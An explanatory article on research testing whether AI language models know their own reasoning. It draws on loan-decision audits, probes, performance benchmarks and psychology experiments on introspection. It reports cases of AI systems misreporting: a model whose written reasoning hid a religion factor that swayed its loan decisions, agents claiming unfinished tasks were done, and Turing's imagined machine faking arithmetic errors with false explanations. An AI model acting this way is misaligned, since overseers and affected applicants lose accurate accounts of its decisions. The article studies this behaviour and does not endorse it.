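# Tests of Whether an AI System Has Accurate Knowledge of Its Own Reasoning

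## What it means for an AI system to know its own reasoning

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually reply fluently when asked why they gave an answer or how sure they are. Researchers have developed tests that check whether such replies are true. Some of the ideas come from psychology, which has studied introspection for more than a hundred years and, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), still has trouble defining it. Results on language models are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and concludes that if models have any special access to their own inner states, that access is narrow and often fails. The tests do not determine whether the systems are conscious.

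In a hypothetical case, a bank asks a language model to decide on a loan application, and the model refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, the model writes that the applicant's income was too low. What would make that explanation true?

An AI system's statement that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was low is true only if the low income helped produce the refusal. The income may well be low, and the bank's rules may well set a minimum, but these facts don't show that income affected the decision. An outsider can test this by raising the income on the form and changing nothing else, which should make the model more likely to approve. This test can miss income's effect if the applicant also has a terrible credit history, because the model may refuse either way even though income counted too. Another test is to look inside the system, where numbers carrying the applicant's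 income should have pushed the calculation towards refusal.

A model's written reasoning can leave out a factor that changed its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, refused one version and approved the other. Both times its reasoning discussed the same ratio of debt to income, once as an insurmountable problem and once as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither text gave religion as a factor. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. This effect is small, and for most applicants the sentence about religion changed nothing. Where the decision did flip, the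 model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network: a very large number of simple calculating units, arranged in layers, with connections of different strengths between them. Researchers call these strengths weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer reads the lists and adds something to them. In simplified form, for one token,

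hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Aₙ + Mₙ

where hₙ is the list after layer n. Aₙ is the contribution of attention, a step that brings in information from other positions in the text. Mₙ is the contribution of a further step that works on each position separately. In the loan case, attention might carry the income figure from its line on the form to the place where the decision has to appear.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change each time the network runs. They are the closest thing a language model has to a passing state of mind, and much of the research on self-knowledge is about whether a model can report on them.

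After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. Software picks a token, usually a high-scoring one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, blocked every output except the letters A for approve and B for deny. The letter with the higher score was the model's decision, and the gap between the two scores was its confidence.

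When a model refuses an applicant and then explains why, it produces the refusal in one or a few forward passes and the explanation in later ones. Attention lets the later passes draw on activations from the earlier ones, so information about how the model made its decision could in principle reach the explanation. But the model can also write a plausible explanation from only the application form and the word "refused".

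Training gives a language model plenty of practice at producing the kinds of reasons people give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of model development for non-specialists. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights whenever its predictions are off. A language model's task is to predict the next token in text that includes countless people giving reasons for what they did, presumably including many letters refusing loans.

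Post-training then turns the resulting network into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Neither normally rewards a model for describing its own workings correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, argues that rewards for helpfulness may encourage models to invent convincing explanations. It also cites experiments in which training models specifically to report on themselves made their reports more accurate, so some of the failures may come from current training methods.

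Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it. A system without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube", while a system with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on a coffee bean.

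A chain of thought is a better candidate for the real reasoning than an explanation written afterwards, because its earlier steps are input to every later forward pass and can change the answer. But a single forward pass involves a lot of calculation that never appears in the text, and Claude Sonnet 4's remarks about debt and income were themselves a chain of thought. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat the chain of thought as one more output to monitor and don't assume that it records the internal computation.

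### Reading activations with a probe

Researchers can examine a model's activations without asking the model anything. They most often use a probe, a small classifier that they train on the larger model's activations. The model stays frozen, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) stresses, so the probe reads information from it without changing it.

To find out whether the loan model registers low income, a researcher would run it on a few thousand applications, save the activations from one layer, and label each set according to whether the applicant's income was low. The simplest probe then computes

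score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations and training sets the numbers w and b so that the score comes out positive for low-income applicants and negative for the rest. If the probe also sorts new applications correctly, the activations contain information about income.

A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and measure how much better the real one does. Even a good probe shows only that information is present, not that the model used it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The loan model could encode income clearly and still refuse a loan for another reason.

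To test whether the network uses the information the probe found, researchers can remove the corresponding direction from the activations and see whether the decisions change. If refusals drop, income information contributed to them. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information in another form elsewhere.

### Four things a system might know about itself

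Asking whether a model knows its own reasoning can mean asking whether it can tell if its answer is right, predict what it would do in another case, name the considerations that led to its answer, or describe the computation it ran. A model can do one of these and fail at the others.

An AI system's confidence can be accurate even if the system has no knowledge of its own reasoning. Suppose that when a loan model is 90% confident that a borrower will repay, nine in ten such borrowers do. Psychologists would count this as metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking. But the model could have acquired this skill by training on old loan records, and still be unable to identify which lines on the form its decisions depend on. A model could also list its reasons perfectly and be far too confident that they are good reasons.

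A model can also predict its own decision correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a model refuses applicants from a certain postcode, where incomes happen to be low. Asked about a new low-income applicant from that postcode, it correctly predicts that it would refuse, but wrongly gives income as the reason. The error will go unnoticed until income and postcode no longer match, as when a well-paid applicant from the same postcode applies. A model that gives a correct reason can still make wrong predictions, because it might know that income counted against an applicant without knowing how much more income would have changed the decision.

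Describing the computation accurately requires more than identifying the right consideration. Suppose income really is the cause this time, and the model writes that it divided monthly debt by monthly income, got 46%, and compared this with a limit of 40%. The model has identified the right consideration, but it may never have done that division. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss evidence that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each covering a narrow range of number patterns, rather than the one general procedure a person would expect. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use for calculations. Special training may make their descriptions more accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training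 models to predict, among other things, the effects of interventions on their activations, and reports that a model learned to explain itself more accurately than other models could explain it.

So "the model knows why it refused the loan" is too vague to test. A high score on a test of one of these abilities is only weak evidence of the others, and people often conflate them when making claims about AI self-knowledge.

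### True reports and introspective reports

A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own states, reasons, abilities or behaviour. To score a self-report, researchers must compare it with an independently established fact, called the ground truth. Even in the loan case, the ground truth can be hard to establish, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

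A model's self-report can match the ground truth without the model having introspected, that is, learned about its internal state from that state itself. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the network design that most language models use). The description is correct, but the model gives it because developers trained it to, and it would not need to inspect its own architecture to do so.

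The loan model could be right about income in much the same way. Low income is a standard reason for refusing a loan, so a model that had learned what refusal letters look like would give that reason whether or not income had mattered. Researchers call a sincere-sounding explanation a confabulation when it does not come from the process it describes, even if it happens to be true. The loan model's explanation can be recognized as a confabulation because the model would have written the same sentence if the postcode had been the cause.

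A model can also give a true report without introspection by inferring it from its own past decisions. After twenty decisions in one conversation, it could reread them, notice that it had refused everyone below a certain income, and say so. This inference is sound, but a bank clerk with the same transcript could make it too. Many experiments therefore look for privileged access, which is information about the system that the system can use but an outsider with the same visible evidence cannot. Researchers disagree about how much more is needed for introspection.

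A true report is useful to the bank however the model produced it, but the method affects when reports will be wrong. An explanation based on typical refusal letters will be right about typical refusals and wrong about strange ones, and people mostly ask for explanations when a decision looks strange.

### Why accurate reports would be useful

Asking a model about its reasoning is attractive largely for practical reasons. Examining activations takes specialist tools and access to the model's internals, whereas anyone can type a follow-up question. If the answers were reliable, a bank could ask its loan model why it had refused an application, learn that the postcode was the reason, and fix the problem. Supervisors of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement, could rely on what the agents report about their own work. At present they can't. Van Duijn and colleagues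 cite a study in which agents reported tasks as finished when the state of the computer showed they weren't.

Models also make claims about themselves that are hard to check, such as that they have no hidden goals or that they enjoy a conversation. How seriously to take these claims depends partly on how accurately the same model describes itself when its claims can be checked. Barez and colleagues consider self-reports a good source of hypotheses to test with other methods, but no basis for concluding that a model has no hidden objective. Lindsey suggests, more speculatively, that better introspection could make a model better at deception.

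### Where the tests get their ground truth

Researchers have found several ways to establish a fact about a model that they can check its self-report against. They can observe the fact in the model's behaviour, reveal it by changing the input, train it into the model, or look for it in the activations. In concept injection, they create the fact by adding the pattern for a known concept to the activations.

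| Kind of test | What the loan model would have to report | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | Whether it would refuse a given applicant, or how likely its decision is to be right | Its actual decisions, or the known correct answers |
| Changed input | Which lines on the form mattered | Its decisions on copies of the form with one line altered |
| Trained-in fact | How heavily it weighs income | The weighting that researchers gave it by fine-tuning |
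| Comparison with internal activity | How it got from the form to the refusal | Probes of its activations and interventions on them |
| Concept injection | Whether it notices an out-of-place concept, and which one | The concept that researchers added |

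## What the Turing test, the coffee test and reasoning benchmarks measure instead

The best-known tests of AI check what a system can do, such as hold a conversation, make coffee or solve a maths problem. A system could pass them all and still be wrong about how it did so.

### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. People often quote an easier rule, under which the machine only has to fool 30% of interrogators after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this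 figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about computers around the year 2000.

In the usual modern Turing test, a judge chats with one person and one machine and has to pick the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a controlled study of this kind by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and each judge had five minutes to chat with both partners. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. In a second study, with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 59% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the result already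 meets Turing's standard or something close to it.

The high scores depended on a prompt that told the models to play an introverted young person who knew a lot of internet slang. Without it, GPT-4.5's score fell by about half, to 36%. The prompt is unlikely to have made that much difference to what GPT-4.5 knows about its own reasoning.

Turing expected a good player to hide how it worked. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and then gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, when the correct sum is 105,721. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. If the interrogator asked such a machine what had gone wrong, a good reply would be that it forgot to carry a one, which would produce 105,621. The machine would lose the game if it truthfully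 said that it had been programmed to make the error.

### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test that a robot passes by entering an average American home, figuring out how to make coffee, and making it. The robot has to find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water and press the right buttons.

Robots have done large parts of the coffee test. In January 2024 Figure AI showed a humanoid robot, Figure 01, operating a Keurig coffee machine after learning from video demonstrations. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh described ELLMER, a system in which a robotic arm takes verbal instructions, examines its surroundings and makes coffee, adjusting when something gets in its way. Neither robot had to start by entering a stranger's home, as Wozniak's test requires.

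Because the house is unfamiliar, a robot can't pass the coffee test by repeating movements it memorized in one kitchen. But many other methods could work. One robot might open the cupboard above the kettle because it has seen many kitchens with mugs there, and another because it opens every cupboard from left to right. Both end up with coffee, and the test has no way to grade their answers if someone asks why they opened that cupboard.

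### Reasoning benchmarks

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems with known answers. In the simplest kind, a program ignores the chain of thought and compares the final answer in each of the model's responses with an answer key. The score is the percentage that match.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) criticizes current benchmarks for measuring what a model knows but not whether it can tell which of its answers to trust. Two models that each get 80 out of 100 problems right receive the same score, even if one can point to most of its 20 wrong answers and the other is equally sure of all 100.

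Models now do so well on many of these tests that *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) describes the leading benchmarks as saturating, meaning that little room is left at the top to tell good models apart. Broader tests have left more room. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compared models with a well-educated adult in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with particularly bad results for storing long-term memories. ARC Prize (2026), which runs a competition on unfamiliar puzzles, describes its latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as easy for humans but still hard for AI as of mid-2026. It consists of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

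ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorize them. This is a good defence against a system that has stored the answers, but it does less to distinguish between two systems that work out a new game by different methods.

### Two programs that multiply

Suppose two programs multiply whole numbers from 0 to 99. The first uses the method that children learn at school. For 47 × 36 it computes

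47 × 6 = 282

47 × 30 = 1,410

282 + 1,410 = 1,692

The second program has a table of all 10,000 possible products and reads the entry in row 47, column 36. Both programs score 100%, and adding more questions from the same range will never distinguish them.

Suppose that each program also prints "I multiplied 47 by 6 and by 30, then added the results." This is true only of the first program. A teacher who checked the working would give both full marks, because the arithmetic is correct. If the second program truthfully printed "I looked it up", it would probably get a lower mark.

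Someone could tell the programs apart by going beyond the test and asking for 123 × 45, which isn't in the big table. Tampering with the programs would also work. If someone changes one entry in the big table, the second program gets one product wrong. The first program has a small table too, because the school method relies on knowing products like 7 × 6. If someone changes that product from 42 to 43, the first program gets 718 of the 10,000 questions wrong, which are all the questions where one number contains a 7 and the other contains a 6. The pattern of errors provides evidence of the program's method, which a perfect score can't do.

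The same problem applies to language models, whose rules of thumb for arithmetic match neither program.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a far larger table to argue that sensible conversation is not enough to establish intelligence. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing, and a machine stores them all. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. Its replies are sensible for the whole hour, but the machine does nothing except search, so Block concluded that any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

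Turing had considered a cruder device, a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. He thought an examiner's follow-up questions would distinguish a machine from such a device. Block's machine would answer the follow-up questions because its table contains replies to those too.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table. A judge who asks ten questions, choosing each from a million possibilities, can take the conversation in 10⁶⁰ directions, and the table needs a reply for each. The Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So when a real machine does well in long, open conversations, that is decent evidence that it works out at least some of its replies instead of looking them all up. Block could accept this, since his argument is about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be possible. But the argument gives little reason to suspect that an actual chatbot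 is a lookup table.

The argument is much stronger when the question is self-knowledge. The two multiplication programs are easy to build and show that the same output can come from different processes. Block's machine also shows that self-reports could be completely false without affecting the score. If the judge asked how it came up with a remark about the sea, the machine might reply that the question had reminded it of a childhood holiday. That reply is in the table because a sensible person could have written it, but it doesn't describe what the machine did. Changing it to "I found this line by searching" would make the machine easier to catch.

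### Why a conversation is a poor examination

Turing defended the game by comparing it to a viva voce, a spoken exam that tests whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan.

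This question is a good test of whether the machine understands poetry. The examiner can say the line aloud and hear that the machine is right about the rhythm, but that doesn't show whether the machine chose "summer's" because of the rhythm. The line is Shakespeare's, and a machine that had copied it could give the same answer.

A judge who has only the conversation must decide whether an explanation is plausible, and a confabulation can be as plausible as the truth. It may be more so, because the true account of a neural network's answer could be long, strange and full of numbers. The judges in Jones and Bergen's study also relied on their own ideas of how a person sounds and, according to Dolan, tended to pick as the human the partner who made small typos or didn't know something. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the test increasingly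 measures "humanlikeness", while Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models".

A machine can even give a convincing account of a particular person's thoughts. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the system and the real person at the same time, and identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too few correct answers to rule out guessing. One topic in this game is how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. If the system justifies its plan with the kind of reason the real person would give, friends will count that in its favour, regardless of how the system produced the plan.

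### What performance tests do well

Performance tests have a big practical advantage because people can agree on the score. Anyone can check whether a machine has made a cup of coffee, and the answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on which model is taking the test. But the true explanation of a model's answer is different for each model and may take a series of experiments to find.

Some self-knowledge also helps performance. A model that detects a mistake halfway through a proof can go back and fix it, so it will score higher than an otherwise identical model that doesn't. Turing expected machines to use information about themselves in this way, by predicting the effects of changes to their own structure and modifying their programs after observing the results. A high score on a long and difficult task is therefore some evidence that a system monitors its own work.

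The evidence is indirect, though, because a system can notice a mistake without acting on it. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes a simple farming game in which Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. The model wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then wrote that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. A model that never noticed the problem would have got the same result. *MIRROR* (2026), a larger benchmark of whether models use self-knowledge to make better decisions, also found that showing models how well their confidence had matched their accuracy brought no significant improvement, while external constraints cut the rate of confident failures from 60% to 14%.

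### Whether tests of general ability include metacognition

At least one recent plan for measuring general ability does include metacognition, as one of ten faculties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI systems with people on these faculties. A system and a representative sample of adults would take the same tasks, many for each faculty, and the system's score would be the percentage of people it beat.

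The framework divides metacognition into knowledge of oneself, monitoring and control. It splits these into ten abilities, including knowing one's limitations, knowing one's own habits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors, correcting them, and judging where a piece of information came from. None of the ten is the ability to give the true reason for a particular answer. Knowing one's habits comes closest, but a system could learn its habits from a record of its past behaviour. Burnell and colleagues deliberately score what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. They also list generating internal thoughts as an ability, but say that these thoughts may be difficult or impossible to evaluate.

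The framework gives score profiles only for hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition is one of the areas that lack good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition with $200,000 in prizes to create tests for metacognition and four other faculties. Some narrower benchmarks already exist, such as *The Metacognitive Probe*, which compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy.

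The table compares the performance tests with DeepMind's proposal and with tests that score self-reports directly.

| Test | What earns the score | Who holds the ground truth | How a system could pass without knowing its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | The judge's belief that the machine is the human | The organizers, who know which partner is the machine | Give the reasons a person would give |
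| Coffee test | A cup of coffee | Anyone who looks in the mug | Make the coffee by any method, with no true account of it |
| Reasoning benchmark | Final answers that match the key | Whoever wrote the answer key | Solve or memorize the problems and invent the explanation |
| DeepMind's proposed metacognition tasks | Results on tasks such as judging confidence and noticing errors, compared with people's | Whoever sets the tasks and knows the right answers | Learn which kinds of question it usually gets wrong |
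| Test of self-reports | A match between the report and an established fact about the system | Researchers, who establish the fact by experiment | Give a typical reason that happens to be true |

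## What experiments on people showed about reports of one's own reasons

People also give fluent reasons for what they do, and psychologists were using experiments to check those reasons long before language models existed. Many tests of AI self-reports use designs taken from those experiments.

### Stockings, detergent and a job application

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected it, virtually everyone said no, and most seemed to find the question strange.

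Nisbett and Wilson had found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of clothes. In another study they introduced the influence deliberately. They had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them questions such as "Name a detergent", for which the target answer was Tide. Across eight such cues, memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

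When experimenters plant a cause, they can learn its true effect by comparing students who memorized the word pairs with students who didn't. But the comparison shows only the effect on the group, not which students were affected. Of 100 students who memorized the pairs, about 20 would give the target answer, and about 10 of those would have given it anyway. A student who says they answered "Tide" because their mother uses it may be one of those 10, and so may be right.

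Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with the people around them. For example, someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may have consulted their private knowledge only to check that no one they strongly disliked had come. If people explain themselves this way, an outsider should be able to guess the same reasons.

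Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five factors, including whether the file mentioned excellent academic results, good looks or coffee she had spilled over the interviewer's desk, so they could measure how much each factor changed the ratings. The readers then reported how much each factor had influenced them. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such factors would affect their opinion of someone. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

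| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers correctly reported what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, probably because everybody knows what is supposed to count as a sign of it. The observers were right about it too, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports closely matched the observers' answers but had almost no relation to what had actually influenced the readers' judgments.

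Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's reports show awareness of a cause only if they are more accurate than the guesses of observers who know only the general situation. Researchers can apply the same standard to a language model by testing whether a second model explains or predicts the first model's behaviour as well as the first model does.

Some readers may have introspected even though they did no better than the observers. A reader who noticed the academic results raising her opinion would give the same answer as an observer who guessed that they had. The comparison is most useful where outsiders tend to guess wrong. The correlations above also come from group averages over only five factors, so they could hide individual readers who knew their own reasons well.

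### Reasons for a choice nobody made

An experiment with photographs made it possible to catch individual people giving false reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter slid the photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of those rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

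Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. Including those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the figure to 26% at most. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces noticed no more than 27% at the time. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but been afraid to say so.

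Some of the explanations can't have been true. A person who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair, when only the woman in the swapped photograph had dark hair. Other explanations fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile. So participants' explanations sometimes reflected their original preference even though they had missed the swap.

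Three raters scored the explanations without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of choices the participants had made and of choices they hadn't. This is a good reason not to treat fluency as evidence that a report is true, whether it comes from a person or a chatbot.

Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that people make up their reasons for ordinary choices too. Their results don't establish this, because true and invented reasons could sound alike. The participants may also have had good reasons when they pointed, then forgotten which face they had pointed to. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which they say no experimental programme had done.

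Surgeons have treated some patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these split-brain patients a chicken claw that only his left hemisphere could see and a snowy scene that only his right hemisphere could see. When asked to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The surgery makes it unusually clear that this explanation was a confabulation, but it also makes the case a poor guide to how often people with intact brains confabulate.

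### Objections to the early experiments

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can reliably report what they were paying attention to if someone asks promptly and in the right way. They thought that the researchers in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had asked badly. Some researchers asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average, which invites speculation. Others asked people how they would have reacted under different conditions, which they could not answer from memory. In many cases the questions also came too late.

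People gave more accurate reasons when they were asked better questions. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people sorted cards and explained each placement. Their reason didn't fit the placement on only 2 of 1,962 trials. In another experiment, people stated their rule as they sorted, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But card sorting is much simpler than judging a job applicant. Stating a rule aloud may also influence what a person does next, much as a chain of thought can influence a model's answer.

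*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out four requirements for a test of awareness. Researchers should ask about the information that actually drove the decision, ask soon afterwards, give people the same cues they had when deciding, and avoid distortions such as embarrassment. The stockings study may fail two of these requirements. Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Newell and Shanks add, following a 1978 argument by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, that position probably didn't drive the decision at all.

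Suppose a shopper inspects the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the last. Because the pairs are identical, the shopper always ends up choosing the right-most one. The shopper was comparing quality, as they said, and position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

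If this is right, the shoppers gave a fair account of how they chose, although they were wrong that one pair was better. But Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask them whether they had compared the pairs in this way, so the explanation remains a guess. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Someone could be aware of comparing two pairs of stockings without knowing what made them choose one over the other.

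The cause planted in a test must therefore be something the person could have weighed as a reason. Otherwise, the question about it may not address the decision the person actually made.

### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

Some researchers have asked people how heavily they weighed facts in plain view, rather than testing for hidden influences, and then inferred the real weights from a long series of decisions. Early results were discouraging. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the weights the brokers stated had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their stock selections.

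People may have struggled partly because they find it hard to express their weights as numbers. In another study that Newell and Shanks describe, family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of inferred weights, one of which was their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to how they decided. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

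Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a larger and more careful version. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each with scores on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. In the simplest model of such choices, a person gives each option the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

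where each x is the option's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives it, and then picks the option with the higher value. A computer searches for the weights that best account for the 100 choices. Only 40% of people seemed to choose in this way, so the researchers also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full sum, which could have made accurate people look mistaken.

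Afterwards the participants reported their own weights. For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the reported and inferred weights. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half the people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which makes an accurate report easy, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists and others from the field had predicted 0.44 for the home studies, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

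The participants also did better than observers, who each saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights accurately. This is a much tougher comparison than Nisbett and Bellows used, because their observers saw no decisions. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with the participants' 0.80 and 0.57.

This is good evidence that people have privileged access to some of their reasons. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because a participant who already knew, for example, that they hated traffic could report this without observing how they made the choices. Morris and colleagues checked one version of this worry and found that observers with a similar background to the participant did no better than other observers. The conditions also favoured accurate reports, because the attributes were listed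 on the screen and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

These results are compatible with the older ones, since people seem to report well on considerations they deliberately weighed and badly on influences they didn't think of as considerations. Accuracy was good on average, but individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as more insightful were no more accurate.

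Morris and colleagues had to infer participants' actual preferences from their choices, because researchers can't give a person a chosen preference, such as one for large kitchens. Researchers can do something like this to a language model by fine-tuning it, and several AI tests depend on this.

### Confidence and the cues behind it

Psychologists have also studied whether people know how likely they are to be right. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words, predict after each pair whether they will remember it, and later take a test. Their predictions are moderately accurate. The obvious explanation is that they can sense how strong each memory is.

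Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that people use cues to estimate how well they will remember something, rather than sensing the strength of the memory directly. A learner may notice that two words are related, that an item feels familiar, or that an answer comes to mind easily. These cues usually accompany good memory, so the estimates are usually sensible. Koriat points out that one person's estimates moderately predict how well someone else will remember the same items, probably because the same items are hard for everyone. The accuracy that comes from this shared difficulty can't be evidence that people sense their own memory.

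The cues can also mislead. In one study that Koriat describes, people practised related word pairs until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, though they had expected the opposite. In Koriat's own four experiments, repeating items or showing them for longer improved memory more than people expected. Practice made people underconfident overall, but better at predicting which pairs they would remember and which they would forget. So a person's overall confidence can become less accurate while they get better at telling their good answers from their bad ones.

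This ability is hard to measure because being good at a task makes a person's confidence more informative. Suppose people have to say whether they have seen each of a series of words before. Someone with an excellent memory finds most words clearly old or clearly new, and makes mistakes mainly on the few in between. If they report how clear each case felt, their confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Someone with a poor memory who reports in the same way will look worse at judging their own accuracy.

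Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that psychologists have developed measures from signal-detection theory to deal with this problem. The theory measures how well someone does the task itself with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

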